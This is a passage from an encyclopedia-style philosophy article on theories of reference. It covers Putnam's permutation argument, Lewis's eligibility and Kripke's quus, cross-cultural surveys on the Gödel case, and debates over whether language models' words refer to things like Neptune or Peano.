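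Kripke's story about Gödel and Schmidt raises a more specific problem. If a speaker believes only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, her belief is true if "Gödel" refers to Schmidt and false if it refers to Gödel. Charity therefore seems to favour Schmidt, as descriptivism did. Interpretationists can reply that we should interpret the whole community together. Gödel's friends and colleagues used the name in thousands of true statements about where he lived and what he ate, and nearly all of them would be false of Schmidt. Interpretationists can also change the standard. In 1973 Richard Grandy proposed that interpreters should attribute beliefs that are intelligible for someone in the speaker's position, whether or not they are true. A person who believes what her textbook told her about Gödel meets this standard. So does Le Verrier, whose mistakes about Neptune's orbit are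 intelligible because he relied on the Titius–Bode rule.

### Swapping two planets

Interpretationism faces a different objection even if truth is the right standard. Putnam (1977), in *Realism and Reason*, imagined a theory that passes every test we could apply. It is consistent and elegant, and as far as anyone can tell it predicts every observation correctly. Mathematical logic guarantees that a consistent theory has a model, which is a collection of objects that makes its sentences true. If the model has as many objects as the world does, we can pair each object in the model with one in the world, and let each word stand for whatever is paired with its referent in the model. The theory is true under this interpretation. Anyone who thinks the theory might still be false has to explain why this interpretation is not the correct one.

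In *Putnam's Paradox*, Lewis (1984) observed that the argument needs very little logic and that the theory doesn't have to be ideal. Almost any consistent theory is true on some interpretation, as long as the world contains enough things. A simpler version of the argument starts with an ordinary interpretation and shuffles the referents, like the exchange of Neptune and Triton that raised a problem for Lewis's conventions.

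Suppose a language has two names and two predicates, and its universe contains only Neptune and Mars. Let *p* be the function that swaps the two planets. In the twisted interpretation, each name refers to the other planet, and each predicate is true of a thing *x* if and only if the ordinary predicate is true of *p*(*x*).

| | Ordinary interpretation | Twisted interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| "Neptune" refers to | Neptune | Mars |
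| "Mars" refers to | Mars | Neptune |
| "is blue" is true of | Neptune | Mars |
| "is red" is true of | Mars | Neptune |

"Neptune is blue" is true in both interpretations, because in the twisted one "Neptune" refers to Mars and "is blue" is true of Mars. "Mars is red" is also true in both. "Neptune is red" and "Mars is blue" are false in both.

The two interpretations give sentences the same truth conditions as well as the same truth values. In the twisted interpretation, "Neptune is blue" is true if and only if *p*(Mars) is blue, and *p*(Mars) is Neptune. If Neptune turned green tomorrow, the sentence would become false in both interpretations. The truth of a sentence built with "not" or "and" depends only on the truth of its parts, so these sentences match too. "Something is blue" is true in the twisted interpretation if and only if *p*(*x*) is blue for some *x*. Since *p* only rearranges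 things, this holds exactly when something is blue. The method works for any number of names and predicates and for any rearrangement of the universe.

Williams mentions one small difference between the two interpretations. If Neptune had existed but Mars had not, "Neptune is blue" could have been true on the ordinary interpretation, but "Neptune" would have referred to nothing on the twisted one. This doesn't help much, because a different twisted interpretation could make "Neptune" refer to a number, and most philosophers who believe in numbers think they exist in every possible world.

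All the evidence the interpreter gathered at the observatory therefore fits both interpretations. Davidson accepted this conclusion. In his view, reference is a device for working out the truth conditions of sentences, and every scheme that yields the right ones is equally good. He added that what we call English is a cluster of languages, one for each scheme. Williams asks what could then make "Neptune" refer to Neptune in one of these languages and to Mars in another, when people use the word the same way in both. He thinks Davidson might have done better to treat truth theories as tools, which can be useful without being true.

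Gamester and Williams, in *Radical parochialism about reference*, distinguish the claim that nothing settles what our words refer to from the claim that our interest in reference is parochial. If it is parochial, people with other interests might describe our language just as well using a twisted relation instead of reference. This second claim is easier to accept because it allows "Neptune" to refer determinately to Neptune. Davidson's conclusion is the first claim, which is much harder to accept because it implies that there was no fact about which planet Peirce and his opponents were discussing.

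### The word "causes"

The obvious response is that Neptune caused astronomers to use the name "Neptune" and Mars did not. Putnam dismissed this because, on the view he was attacking, how "causes" can refer is just as puzzling as how "cat" can. Suppose we add the sentence "Neptune causes our sightings of Neptune" to what astronomers believe. The twisted interpretation can make this sentence true while "Neptune" still refers to Mars, if "causes" is interpreted as a relation that holds between *x* and *y* if and only if *p*(*x*) causes *p*(*y*). Putnam's followers call this the "just more theory" reply, because any requirement we state is more theory that the twisted interpretation can make true.

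Lewis, who credits Michael Devitt with the point, answered that the reply rests on a confusion between two requirements. A causal theorist asks for an interpretation that assigns to "Neptune" the thing that causes our sightings of Neptune, not one that makes the sentence "Neptune causes our sightings of Neptune" true. The twisted interpretation fails this test because Mars doesn't cause those sightings, and reinterpreting the word "causes" doesn't change what Mars does. Similarly, if the law requires a bridge to carry ten tonnes, an engineer can't make a weak bridge comply by giving "tonne" a new meaning.

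Putnam can keep asking what the words in this answer refer to, and the causal theorist can never satisfy him without using more words. Lewis thought this showed only that a sceptic can be unbeatable in debate and still be wrong. He thought Putnam's reply would have more force if words referred however we intend them to. If people made the causal theory true by adopting it, it really would be just more theory, because their decision would consist of more words and thoughts that need interpreting. Lewis concluded that we don't choose how reference works. This also counts against extending Kipper and Soysal's argument to a whole language, because they held that a relation fixes a word's reference only if the speaker intends it to.

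### Some things are easier to refer to

Lewis defended the causal theorist against Putnam and remained a causal descriptivist about particular words. But he thought the twisted interpretations were excluded because some things and classes are more eligible to be referents than others, not because of causation.

The twisted interpretation looks harmless in a universe of two planets, but less so if the language also covers sapphires, tomatoes and everything else, which *p* leaves unchanged. "Is blue" must then be true of Mars and of all blue things except Neptune, a gerrymandered class whose members don't resemble one another in the way blue things do. Williams notes that calling the twisted theory too complicated doesn't settle the matter, because simplicity depends on vocabulary. If a language had a single word for that class, its speakers could state the twisted theory as briefly as we state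 ours. Lewis needed a ranking that doesn't depend on anyone's vocabulary, and thought that nature provides one.

For Lewis, the most eligible properties are those of fundamental physics, such as mass and charge. *Lewis on Reference and Eligibility* explains that he ranked other properties by the length of their shortest definition in fundamental terms. The definition of a cat would be enormously long, but that of a typical gerrymandered class would be much longer. The best interpretation has the best balance of overall eligibility and fit with what speakers say. Speakers can still refer to poor candidates if they go to enough trouble. Lewis described an object made up of the coffee in his cup, the ink in his sentence, a nearby sparrow and his left shoe, and remarked that he had just referred to it.

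Theodore Sider extended the idea from predicates to logical words. Putnam's argument holds the meanings of "not", "and" and "something" fixed while varying all others, and Lewis agreed with a critic that Putnam had no right to treat these words specially. If logical words can also have more or less natural meanings, the ranking can help fix what they mean too. Sider used this to defend debates about what exists. If one sense of "there are" is far more natural than the others, two philosophers who disagree about whether there are really any tables may both be using that sense, even if they seem to be using different ones. Sider has convinced many people, but others who accept that properties differ in naturalness doubt that senses of "there are" do.

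Williams (2007) considers eligibility the best reply interpretationists have but thinks it has severe limitations. One difficulty comes from measuring naturalness by the length of a definition. Defining "planet" and "cat" in terms of mass and charge might take millions of symbols, whereas a few basic terms can define a great many sets of numbers. An interpretation on which astronomers talk only about numbers could then be more eligible than the correct one. John Hawthorne took up this argument in his commentary *Craziness and metasemantics* (2007) and, like Williams, read Lewis as holding that use and naturalness together determine what words mean. *The Role of Naturalness in Lewis's Theory of Meaning* disputes that reading and accepts the formula only as a rule of thumb.

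Another worry is that eligibility could override what people plainly mean. In *Reference Magnets and the Grounds of Intentionality*, Chalmers finds the idea interesting but sees little reason to believe versions on which the world fixes content largely independently of how we think. Ancient astronomers called the Sun a planet. If the most natural class nearby excluded the Sun, a strong preference for natural classes would imply that they had misapplied their own word. Lewis can say that their use outweighed eligibility here, but he admitted that it is vague how the two are weighed against each other.

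### Plus and quus

Kripke's book on Wittgenstein contains a famous example of the same problem for rules. Suppose a woman has never added numbers as large as 57. She now works out that 68 + 57 = 125. A sceptic suggests that by "plus" she has always meant a function called quus, which Kripke defined as follows:

*x* quus *y* = *x* + *y*, if *x* and *y* are both less than 57

*x* quus *y* = 5 otherwise

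If so, she should have answered 5. All the sums she has done fit both functions, so charity gives no reason to prefer either. If she replies that she was following a rule for counting out the total, the sceptic can reinterpret "count" too, just as Putnam reinterpreted "causes".

Lewis's *New Work for a Theory of Universals* (1983) defends a reply that many people give immediately and philosophers tend to dismiss. The reply is that someone who adds goes on in the same way when the numbers get large, whereas someone who follows quus starts to do something different. The woman gave no sign of intending to do anything different, so she meant addition. Lewis thought this was correct, but only if adding really is doing the same thing each time in a way that following quus is not. Eligibility provides that difference.

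Kripke objected that simplicity can help us choose between two hypotheses only if we already know what each would amount to, and the sceptic doubts that there is any fact for them to be about. This is a good answer to someone who treats simplicity as evidence of a hidden fact about the woman's mind. It works less well against Lewis, who thinks that her meaning addition consists in addition being the most eligible function that fits her use. His account can also allow for her mistakes. If she often forgets to carry a digit, some complicated function fits her answers better than addition does, but addition is so much more eligible that it remains the better interpretation.

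### Reasonable thinkers and shared words

Lewis discussed Putnam's argument as a problem about language, but said it would be better to begin with the contents of beliefs and desires. Williams (2021) develops a theory of this kind in *The Metaphysics of Representation*, combining three of the approaches to content in layers.

The bottom layer is perception and the control of movement. Williams compares perceptual states with the metal strip in a thermostat, which bends as the room warms. A particular bend represents a range of temperatures because its function is to occur when the room is in that range. Similarly, a state of the visual system represents something red and round if its function is to occur in response to red, round things. This is a simple form of teleosemantics. Williams doesn't extend it to beliefs, because a person whose mind is working perfectly can have a false belief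 based on good evidence, such as that her garden wall will be standing tomorrow.

Beliefs and desires form the next layer. According to Williams, the correct interpretation of them is the one that makes the person most rational, given what she perceives and does. This explains what is wrong with twisted interpretations. Williams's *Reply to Critics* (2021) describes a woman named Sally who forms general beliefs because they would explain what she has observed. Gerrymandered properties don't explain anything, so if we took her beliefs to be about them, we would make her out to be less reasonable than she is. On this account, natural properties matter because reasonable people think in terms of them, which is less mysterious than a direct attraction between words and nature.

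Imogen Dickie objected by imagining a world in which a demon hits balls about with a tennis racquet as it pleases. Sally happens to see only red balls turn upwards, and infers that all of them do. In her world, colour explains nothing about how balls move, so the ordinary interpretation of "red" seems to have no advantage over a twisted one. Yet Sally can clearly think about a ball that she is following with her eyes. Williams replies that her inference was still a good one, based on misleading evidence. A good explanation has to be simple, predict what she saw and use properties of a suitable kind, but it doesn't have to be true. Dickie could answer that colour is no longer a suitable property in a world where it explains nothing, and Williams concedes that the dispute depends on whether it is.

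Language is the top layer. Williams follows Lewis in holding that words inherit their contents from thoughts through convention, whereas Davidson thought people could communicate without shared conventions. A shared word can also affect the contents of thoughts. If Sally and her teacher both use "Neptune" to express a concept, that is a reason to interpret their concepts alike.

Williams's theory relies on facts about which beliefs and actions are justified, and he doesn't try to explain those facts in other terms. A critic who wants to explain all representation by causes and functions will think that his explanation stops too early. Philosophers also disagree about which standard the best interpretation should meet. Siantonas (2023) proposes that it should make people as well placed as possible to know things, rather than as rational as possible.

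### Interpreting the astronomers of 1846

In late September 1846, Le Verrier believed that a planet was disturbing Uranus, that it was about 33 AU from the Sun at the time, and that Galle had found it. If he was thinking about Neptune, the first and third beliefs were true and well supported, and the second was an understandable mistake. If he was thinking about Mars, all three were absurd, since he knew where Mars was. If he was thinking only of a planet with exactly the orbit he had calculated, there was no such planet, and his delight at Galle's letter was misplaced. Interpreting him as thinking about Neptune clearly makes the best sense of his beliefs and his delight.

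The same reasoning explains why "Vulcan" doesn't refer to Mercury, because Le Verrier could not reasonably have believed that Mercury orbited the Sun inside its own orbit. Nothing else fits his beliefs well enough either, so taking "Vulcan" to refer to some other object would not make him more reasonable than supposing he was wrong that there was such a planet.

The girl in the classroom has almost no beliefs about Neptune, and the few she has would be true of several planets. An interpreter who studied her alone couldn't tell which planet she was asking about. But it makes sense for her to use the word as her teacher does, because she wants an answer her teacher can give. To interpret her, we therefore have to follow the chain of use. The chain thus comes back into the account as part of what makes her question sensible.

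Interpretationism adds to a causal theory by explaining which causes matter. A causal theorist may think this addition unnecessary, since Neptune is the best choice for Le Verrier because it caused his evidence, and for the girl because of where she got the name. Causes and history do mostly determine the referent in these cases. But the fictional George Smith's name came from the teacher's neighbour, and there is little reason to interpret the pupils as talking about that man, because nothing they believe about Smith is based on information about him.

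Interpretationism can also make some progress with the qua problem. Neptune's visible surface contributes almost nothing to the pull on Uranus, so a reasonable astronomer who uses one name to explain both the pull and the sightings is better interpreted as talking about the whole planet. Neptune and Triton together fit this use of the name better than the surface does, but astronomers also say that Triton orbits Neptune, and to make this true of the pair we would have to give "orbits" a less natural meaning. Time-slices of Neptune are harder to exclude. Quine asked what shows that a foreign word for rabbits doesn't refer to brief stages of rabbits, and Lewis admitted that such stages are only a little less eligible than rabbits, if at all.

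## What experiments on people's judgments show

The case against descriptivism rests largely on judgments about imaginary cases. Nearly all philosophers, including most of Kripke's opponents, shared his judgment that people in the Schmidt story are still talking about Gödel. Until the 2000s, hardly anyone had checked whether other people agreed.

### Students in New Jersey and Hong Kong

Psychologists have found that Westerners tend to focus on causes when they describe and classify things, while East Asians rely more on similarity. *Semantics, cross-cultural style* (Machery, Mallon and colleagues, 2004) therefore suggested that Kripke's picture might seem more natural to Westerners and descriptivism to East Asians.

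The researchers gave four short stories in English to undergraduates at Rutgers University in New Jersey and the University of Hong Kong. They kept the answers of 31 Western students at Rutgers and 41 Chinese students in Hong Kong.

Two stories were modeled on the Gödel case. In one, John has heard only that Gödel proved the incompleteness of arithmetic, but Schmidt did the work. In the other, a Hong Kong pupil named Ivy has heard only that Tsu Ch'ung Chih first determined the precise times of the solstices, but Tsu stole the discovery from an astronomer who died soon afterwards. The students had to decide whether John and Ivy, when they use these names, are talking about the person who made the discovery or the person who took the credit.

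The other two stories followed Kripke's example of the prophet Jonah, who could have existed even if nobody did the things the Bible attributes to him. In one, German pupils learn that Attila drove out the Romans and founded Germany. The legend grew from tales about Raditra, a gentle nobleman in what is now Poland, whose name and deeds changed as people retold them until nothing true was left. The question was whether a pupil who says "Attila" is talking about Raditra or a fictional person. The last story, about a Chinese outlaw whose legend began with a kindly monk, had the same structure.

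Each answer that agreed with Kripke scored 1 and each descriptivist answer scored 0, so a student could score from 0 to 2 on each pair of stories. The table gives the mean scores, with standard deviations in brackets.

| | Rutgers | Hong Kong |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel stories | 1.13 (0.88) | 0.63 (0.84) |
| Jonah stories | 1.23 (0.96) | 1.32 (0.76) |

On the Gödel stories, the Rutgers students agreed with Kripke in about 57% of their answers and the Hong Kong students in about 32%, a statistically significant difference. The two groups did not differ significantly on the Jonah stories. Machery and colleagues suggested that these stories may have been too long and complicated, or that both groups were reluctant to suppose that a speaker is talking about nobody.

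The disagreement within each group was at least as striking as the difference between the groups. More than two-fifths of the Rutgers answers to the Gödel stories were descriptivist. The mean and standard deviation imply that about seven of the 31 Rutgers students sided with Kripke on one Gödel story and against him on the other.

### Later surveys

A meta-analysis published in 2021 pooled 13 studies with 4,691 participants. On Gödel stories that kept the original design, 55% of Westerners' answers and 36% of East Asians' agreed with Kripke. Westerners were about 1.4 times as likely to agree with him (95% confidence interval 1.20 to 1.54). Across all kinds of story, the figures were 58% and 50%, and the ratio fell to about 1.2. Results varied so much between studies that a new study using a mixture of stories could easily find no difference. So it is not very surprising that FORRT's *Semantics,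 cross-cultural style*, a record of attempts to repeat the 2004 study, lists one failure and one mixed result.

Some critics suspected that the Hong Kong students had misunderstood how English names work, but Machery et al. (2010) presented evidence that the language of the stories didn't explain the difference. *Individual and Cross-Cultural Differences in Semantic Intuitions* (2016) reports that the difference also persisted after controls for the perspective participants were supposed to take and other features of the materials.

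In *What is in a Name?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2018) found a similar difference in seven-year-olds. They told children and adults a story in which a dog called Max wins a race and then runs off to the North Pole. The announcer sees only Pickles, who came second, and tells the world's newspapers that Pickles won. Years later, Emily, who has learned nothing else about Pickles, says that Pickles won the race. She is right if "Pickles" refers to the dog that fits her description, Max, and wrong if it refers to the dog who had that name.

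The 40 American children judged Emily wrong 60% of the time, and the 30 Chinese children 37%. Among the 47 adults in each country, the figures were 65% and 48%. The Chinese participants rejected plainly false statements in other stories as readily as the Americans did, so they weren't just reluctant to contradict Emily. The difference exists by the age of seven, so university courses in philosophy or science can't explain it. Li and colleagues suggest that Chinese participants may more readily take Emily's point of view, from which her statement seems true.

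*The Gödel case and beyond*, a newer project that PhilPeople lists as forthcoming, compared more than 2,000 Mandarin speakers with English speakers from earlier studies. The Gödel story again produced a robust cultural difference, but stories based on Jonah and Twin Earth did not consistently produce one. It would therefore be wrong to say that Chinese speakers hold a descriptivist view of reference in general.

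### What the question asks

When Mary sees Smith raking leaves and calls him "Jones", the person she has in mind differs from the person the name refers to in English. Several philosophers objected that the question "Who is John talking about?" could be about either. Justin Sytsma and Jonathan Livengood found a related problem when they asked participants how they had understood the question. Of 73 people, 44 said it was about who John *thinks* he is talking about, not who he is actually talking about. When Sytsma and Livengood reworded the question to make the narrator's perspective clear, agreement with Kripke rose from 39% to 74%.

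Genoveva Martí's more basic objection was that the surveys ask people to judge what a name refers to, while a theory of reference has to explain how people use names. Someone can use a name well and still be wrong about how it works, just as a fluent speaker can be wrong about grammar. Martí suggested a different ending to the Gödel story, in which the fraud comes to light and John laments that Gödel was a thief. If participants agree that Gödel was a thief, they are themselves using the name for the man who stole the proof.

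Machery, Christopher Olivola and Molly de Blanc replied with a survey in India, Mongolia and France. They asked some participants whom Ivy was talking about, and others whether the sentence "Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a great astronomer" would be true if she said it. The two questions produced similar results, and about a third of the second group answered "true". Martí objected that participants were still assessing someone else's words.

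Devitt and Porot (2018), in *The Reference of Proper Names*, think that asking people whether a statement is true tests how they use a name, because judging it true amounts to asserting it oneself. But they consider the test imperfect because it supplies the wording. They preferred elicited production, a technique from linguistics in which people respond in their own words. They asked some participants for their opinion of Tsu Ch'ung Chih, and expected them to admire him if they used the name for the real discoverer but not if they used it for the thief.

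Devitt and Porot also removed a bias from the original story. Its narrator says that Tsu Ch'ung Chih didn't make the discovery, which would be incoherent if the name just meant "the man who made the discovery". They replaced the name with "that man". In a second story, Belgian pupils learn that Ambiorix fought the Romans, but he was really a respected peacetime leader whose friends invented these tales. The table shows how many answers went against descriptivism.

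| | Tsu Ch'ung Chih | Ambiorix |
|---|---|---|
| Answers in participants' own words | 95% of 20 | 100% of 14 |
| Two true-or-false questions | 95% and 81% | 67% and 96% |
| "Who does the name refer to?" | 80% | 92% |

The 67% came from a statement that called Ambiorix "a legendary person who did not really exist". Without the confusing word "legendary", the figure was 81%.

These results undermine the idea that ordinary speakers are evenly divided, although the samples were small. They also show that small changes in wording can greatly affect survey answers. In a pilot study, only 53% of participants chose the thief when asked whom "Tsu Ch'ung Chih" refers to. Devitt and Porot then slightly reworded one sentence of the story and the question, and the figure rose to 80%, then to 90% in a repeat of the study.

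### Tools, games and switched names

In *Semantics, Cross-Category Style*, Toorman and Haukioja asked whether stories of this kind test theories of reference at all. They rewrote the stories with invented words for tools and games, which presumably apply to anything with the right function or rules. In one version, students hear that a "magnometer" measures magnetic fields, but the instruments in question really measure the spectrum of light. If a magnometer is by definition an instrument for measuring magnetic fields, it should sound wrong to say that a magnometer can measure the spectrum of light, but 69% of participants accepted this statement.

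In the main experiment, 1,193 British people each read one story. In ten of the twelve tool and game versions, most answers were of the kind researchers had counted in favour of Kripke. But a further experiment made it unlikely that people think of tools and games in a Kripkean way. When participants read about a device that measured magnetic fields by a new method, 60% called it a magnometer. For four other words, 78% to 98% accepted a new item that fitted the description but had a different structure or material.

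Toorman and Haukioja suspect that participants often just repeat what the narrator has told them. That could also explain some of Devitt and Porot's results, since anyone who has just read that a man stole a discovery is likely to call him a thief. Devitt and Porot had tried to rule out a different explanation, that readers gave the name a new meaning based on the story. They asked people to write as if to someone in Hong Kong, and 89% of 19 usable answers still went against descriptivism, but those people could also have been repeating the narrator.

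However, people's answers do seem to depend partly on whether the word is a name, even if we can't count each answer that agrees with Kripke as support for his theory. On the original Gödel story, 74% of answers agreed with him when the word was a name, but only 49% did when it was a word for a tool and 31% when it was a word for a game.

*Testing name swapping* (Haukioja and Toorman 2025) then used a better test. In its new stories, people mix up two words and begin to use each for what the other originally referred to. Most Western participants judged that names still referred to their original bearers, but they did not judge that words for artefacts or words with definitions kept their original reference. This method does distinguish names from other words, and the result supports Kripke's original picture. It is less favourable to Evans, who used the case of the two babies to argue that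 such a mix-up can change a name's reference.

Eye movements may reveal how people understand a name before they have time to reflect on it. In *Eye-tracking evidence for the causal-historical theory of reference*, Domaneschi, D'Agruma and colleagues (2025) recorded both eye movements and true-or-false judgments in one experiment. The eye movements fitted Kripke's theory, while the judgments fitted descriptivism. They conclude that the two methods can't both be reliable tests of reference. Kripke's theory gains support if eye-tracking is the more reliable method, but the conflicting results alone don't show that it is.

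### Are names ambiguous?

Many participants in Li and colleagues' study gave answers of both kinds, and James Genone and Tania Lombrozo had reported similar inconsistency in 2012. People may answer this way because some words have two meanings, as Shaun Nichols, Ángel Pinillos and Ron Mallon proposed in 2016 for natural kind terms. "Water", for example, might sometimes apply to anything that fits the usual description and sometimes only to the substance with the right causal history. If names worked the same way, "Gödel" could refer to Schmidt in one conversation and to Gödel in another, and neither survey answer would have to be a mistake.

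Devitt and Porot object that ambiguity would explain why people's use of a name varies between contexts, but participants disagree about the same story. A defender of the ambiguity view can reply that the story leaves both meanings open, so readers choose differently. But then we would expect some people to notice the ambiguity, as they do with "bank". None of Devitt and Porot's participants wrote that Tsu Ch'ung Chih was a thief but that, in another sense of the name, he had made a great discovery. The disagreement can also be explained without ambiguity if people use names in only one way but sometimes answer from Ivy's point of view and sometimes from their own.

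### What disagreement would show

Philosophers often use theories of reference to argue about other things. Someone might argue, for example, that ancient astronomers weren't talking about planets because their descriptions of them were mostly false. This argument depends on descriptivism. Mallon, Machery and colleagues argue in *Against Arguments from Reference* that philosophers should give up such arguments, because a theory that accommodated the variation in people's judgments could no longer support them.

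That conclusion would be hard to avoid if people who judge the cases differently also referred differently. Two classmates could then use "Gödel" for different people for years without noticing, because the person who originally had a name is nearly always the one who fits its best-known description. Peano is an exception. People who know him only for the axioms are surprised to learn that Dedekind discovered them first, but they don't find the claim contradictory.

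The theories differ on how much people's judgments count as evidence about reference. If Jackson is right that implicit descriptions both guide people's judgments and fix reference, lasting differences in judgment would suggest differences in reference. For Kripke and Burge, a speaker's judgment is only an opinion about her language, and she can be as wrong about her language as Burge's patient was about arthritis. We therefore can't use a survey to decide between these theories without first assuming something about what judgments show.

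If some people's judgments about reference are mistaken, philosophers need a reason to think their own are not. Machery and colleagues doubt they have one, since a philosophical education may just reinforce the judgments that teachers already accept. Devitt proposes checking everyone's judgments against how people use words, as linguists do. Astronomers in 1847 provided some evidence of this kind without any prompting from researchers, because they kept using "Neptune" for the planet after they learned of Le Verrier's mistakes. This is evidence only against the view that a description containing those mistakes fixed the name's reference.

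Much of the variation in the survey answers probably shows nothing about reference, because it depends on small changes of wording and similar answers turn up for words that hardly anyone thinks work like names. The cultural difference on the Gödel story is more stable and still needs an explanation. It may come from how people read stories about someone with false beliefs. But Devitt and Porot tested only Americans, and the name-swapping result comes from Western participants, so neither experiment shows how Chinese speakers use names.

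## Whether the words of a language model refer

A language model is a neural network that engineers train to predict text. Software cuts a very large collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The network processes some of this text and assigns a probability to every token that might come next. The training procedure adjusts the network's internal numbers to make the actual next token more probable. Engineers usually train the network further on examples of good answers and on people's ratings of its replies. If a user asks the model about Neptune, it may produce the sentence "Neptune has a moon called Triton". Philosophers disagree about whether "Neptune" in that sentence refers to the planet.

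A model trained only on text is like the girl in the classroom who learns the name "Neptune" from her teacher. It has never observed the planet, and it learned the name from people who had learned it from others. In Kripke's picture, the girl's word refers to Neptune because of this chain of use, and because she intended, when she learned the name, to use it as her teacher did. The training text connects the model to earlier speakers in a similar way, but it is much less clear whether a model has intentions, or whether its words need them to refer.

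The question here is whether a language model's words refer, which is separate from whether the model itself refers to anything. For example, if Mary mistakes Smith for Jones and calls him "Jones", the name refers to Jones even though she has Smith in mind.

### The octopus and the ants

In 2020 the computational linguists Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that a system trained only on linguistic form can't learn meaning, because meaning connects words with something outside language. They imagined a superintelligent octopus that learns English by eavesdropping on people on land. As Koch recounts in *Babbling Stochastic Parrots?*, the octopus might imitate their use of "coconut" perfectly and still not know what the word means. It has never been on land, so it can't connect anything it hears with coconuts.

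Mandelkern and Linzen (2024), in *Do Language Models' Words Refer?*, point out that Bender and Koller's argument is about what a system can learn and doesn't directly consider whether such a system could produce meaningful words. The difference matters because speakers can refer to things they can't recognise. Putnam couldn't tell an elm from a beech, yet his word "elm" referred to elms. If words referred only to what their speakers could recognise, many of our own words would refer to nothing.

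Mandelkern and Linzen compare two ways the sentence "Peano proved that arithmetic is incomplete" might appear. In the first, ants wandering through sand leave a trail in that shape. In the second, Luke, who is taking a logic class, sends the sentence in a text message. All he has ever read about Peano is an article consisting of that one sentence. The ants' trail isn't about anybody, but Luke's message is a false statement about Peano, even though his only substantive belief about Peano is true of Gödel. His message is about Peano because his use of the name traces back, through the article, to Peano.

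If engineers trained a language model on the same article, the model's word would lead back to Peano too. Mandelkern and Linzen describe the training text as "forms with particular histories of referential use". They think these histories may be enough to give the model's words referents, even if the model has no access to the histories.

They don't claim to have proved this. They think it depends on whether a model belongs to our speech community, as Luke does and the ants don't. The main evidence that it does is that it converses in apparently ordinary ways. They allow that a speaker may need an intention to use words as her community does, but only of the undemanding kind that we ascribe to small children. They leave open whether models have such an intention.

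Their last example is Izzy, who has lived in a sensory deprivation chamber since birth and knows the world only through text on a screen. He learns to send messages such as "Get me out of here!" Most people would accept that when Izzy writes "Peano", he refers to Peano. The example answers the octopus argument well, because Izzy is as cut off from coconuts as the octopus is. But it doesn't show that words can refer without intentions, since Izzy is a human who wants to get out.

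### Is the history enough?

In *Language Models and Externalism*, Ostertag argues that a word's history can't fix its reference by itself. He holds that an explanation answers a question of the form "Why this rather than that?" and must mention something that makes the difference. If John developed paresis and José and Maryan didn't, the explanation may be that only John had untreated syphilis. Similarly, "water" refers to H₂O rather than XYZ because H₂O played a part in the word's history on Earth and XYZ didn't. But that history doesn't explain why "water" refers to H₂O rather than oxygen, because oxygen was also present whenever people used the word for a sample of water. Deference to chemists doesn't solve the problem. Chemists also call impure samples "water", and what they count as water varies with the experiment, so we would have to explain which of their uses the rest of us defer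 to.

This is a version of the qua problem, and it is serious for anyone who thinks that causal history alone fixes reference. But it concerns how "water" first got its reference. People singled out the liquid, however they did it, long before anyone built a language model, and the model only has to inherit that reference.

Ostertag's other objection is therefore more damaging. A model without the intention that Kripke required of each new speaker can't be part of a chain of use. Ostertag accepts that a model's words could in principle refer if models had such intentions, or if reference didn't depend on deferring to other speakers, but he doubts that either is true.

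Baggio and Murphy, in *On the referential capacity of language models*, reject the assumption, shared by both sides, that words refer to things. They hold that words are more like instructions to the mind, which speakers with intentions and a picture of the world use to refer. The ants' trail and Luke's message give a reader the same data, and the difference lies in how the reader responds. Baggio and Murphy add that the argument from history works at best for names and words like "water". It is unclear what the history of "democracy" would lead back to, or which place "here" would pick out when a model uses it.

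The point about "democracy" and "here" is fair, and it limits what Mandelkern and Linzen can conclude. But if a model produces "Peano taught in Bologna", people need to be able to say that the sentence is false, not just that some readers give it a false interpretation, and this is hard to explain if words never refer. Baggio and Murphy recognise this problem. They suggest that the sentence is *about* Peano, because it has the subject matter it would have if a person had written it, although neither the model nor its words refer to him. But if the sentence is about Peano, and false because of where he taught, Baggio and Murphy have accepted most of what Mandelkern and Linzen wanted to show.

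Baggio and Murphy also imagine a model trained only on ant trails that happen to spell out English sentences. They think it obvious that this model would have no philosophical importance, even if it were as fluent as one trained on Wikipedia. Mandelkern and Linzen can agree that its word "Peano" would refer to nobody, because the trails have no causal connection to him. They must then accept that two models could be identical inside and yet differ in what their words refer to, but anyone who accepts Putnam's story about the two Oscars already accepts this about people.

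### Design in place of an intention

Koch assumes that language models have no mental states and argues that their words refer anyway. Like Devitt, he thinks that a speaker needs the intention to preserve a name's reference only when she learns the name. After that, she only has to avoid forming an intention to use it differently, and a system that can't form intentions meets this condition automatically. The intention at the time of learning ensures continuity between other people's uses of the name and her own, and it excludes cases like that of someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. Koch argues that a model's design ensures the same continuity, because engineers build models to use words as people use them in the training text.

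Green, in *Large Language Models and the Varieties of Meaning*, objects that models don't use words just as people do. Models rely on statistics about where words occur, and a model without perception can't look at a beach ball and call it red. Koch replies in *What does it take to establish reference in LLMs?* that he was describing what engineers build models to do, not how models do it. He adds that someone who couldn't apologise or give warnings could still use names. This reply seems right, because Kripke's picture doesn't require speakers to recognise the things they name.

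Green prefers an argument based on J. L. Austin's phatic act, the act of uttering words as words of a particular language, in accordance with its grammar. Someone can perform a phatic act without knowing what the words mean. Green can utter the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka" knowing only that it consists of a noun and a verb, and the sentence still means that the dog barks. Dust that settled on a table in the same shape would not be words. Since language models are sensitive to grammar, Green concludes that they perform phatic acts and that their words have their usual meanings. The argument would apply to "and" and "might" as well as to names.

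Koch answers that phatic acts require intentions too. If someone's cough sounds like "go", she hasn't uttered the word. He also argues that knowledge of grammar is far too general to connect a name with its bearer. Suppose he makes up the name "Buguhajorishka" and, unknown to him, somebody has that name. His use of it may be grammatical, but he hasn't referred to that person. Green could say that a speaker must have got the word from people who already use it, but then the word's history connects it to its bearer, as Koch thinks.

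Wheeler, in *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?*, agrees with Koch that a model's words can refer but thinks Koch has misunderstood why. In his view, training uses what people have written only as data about which words tend to follow which. A model doesn't join the chains of use that run through its training text, just as someone who counts the occurrences of "and" in a philosophy book doesn't take part in the book's arguments. Wheeler relies partly on ChatGPT's answers about how it works, which are weak evidence.

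Wheeler holds that a model's words refer because its designers intended it to give true and relevant answers, and they succeeded. He compares the model to a thermostat, which can display a true statement about the temperature without having any intentions. He also gives the example of an email account he shares with his son, where both men, each called Samuel, get automatic messages from the bank addressed to "SAMUEL". Although nobody at the bank has either man in mind, each message is for one of them in particular because of the details he gave the bank and the purposes of the people who run the system.

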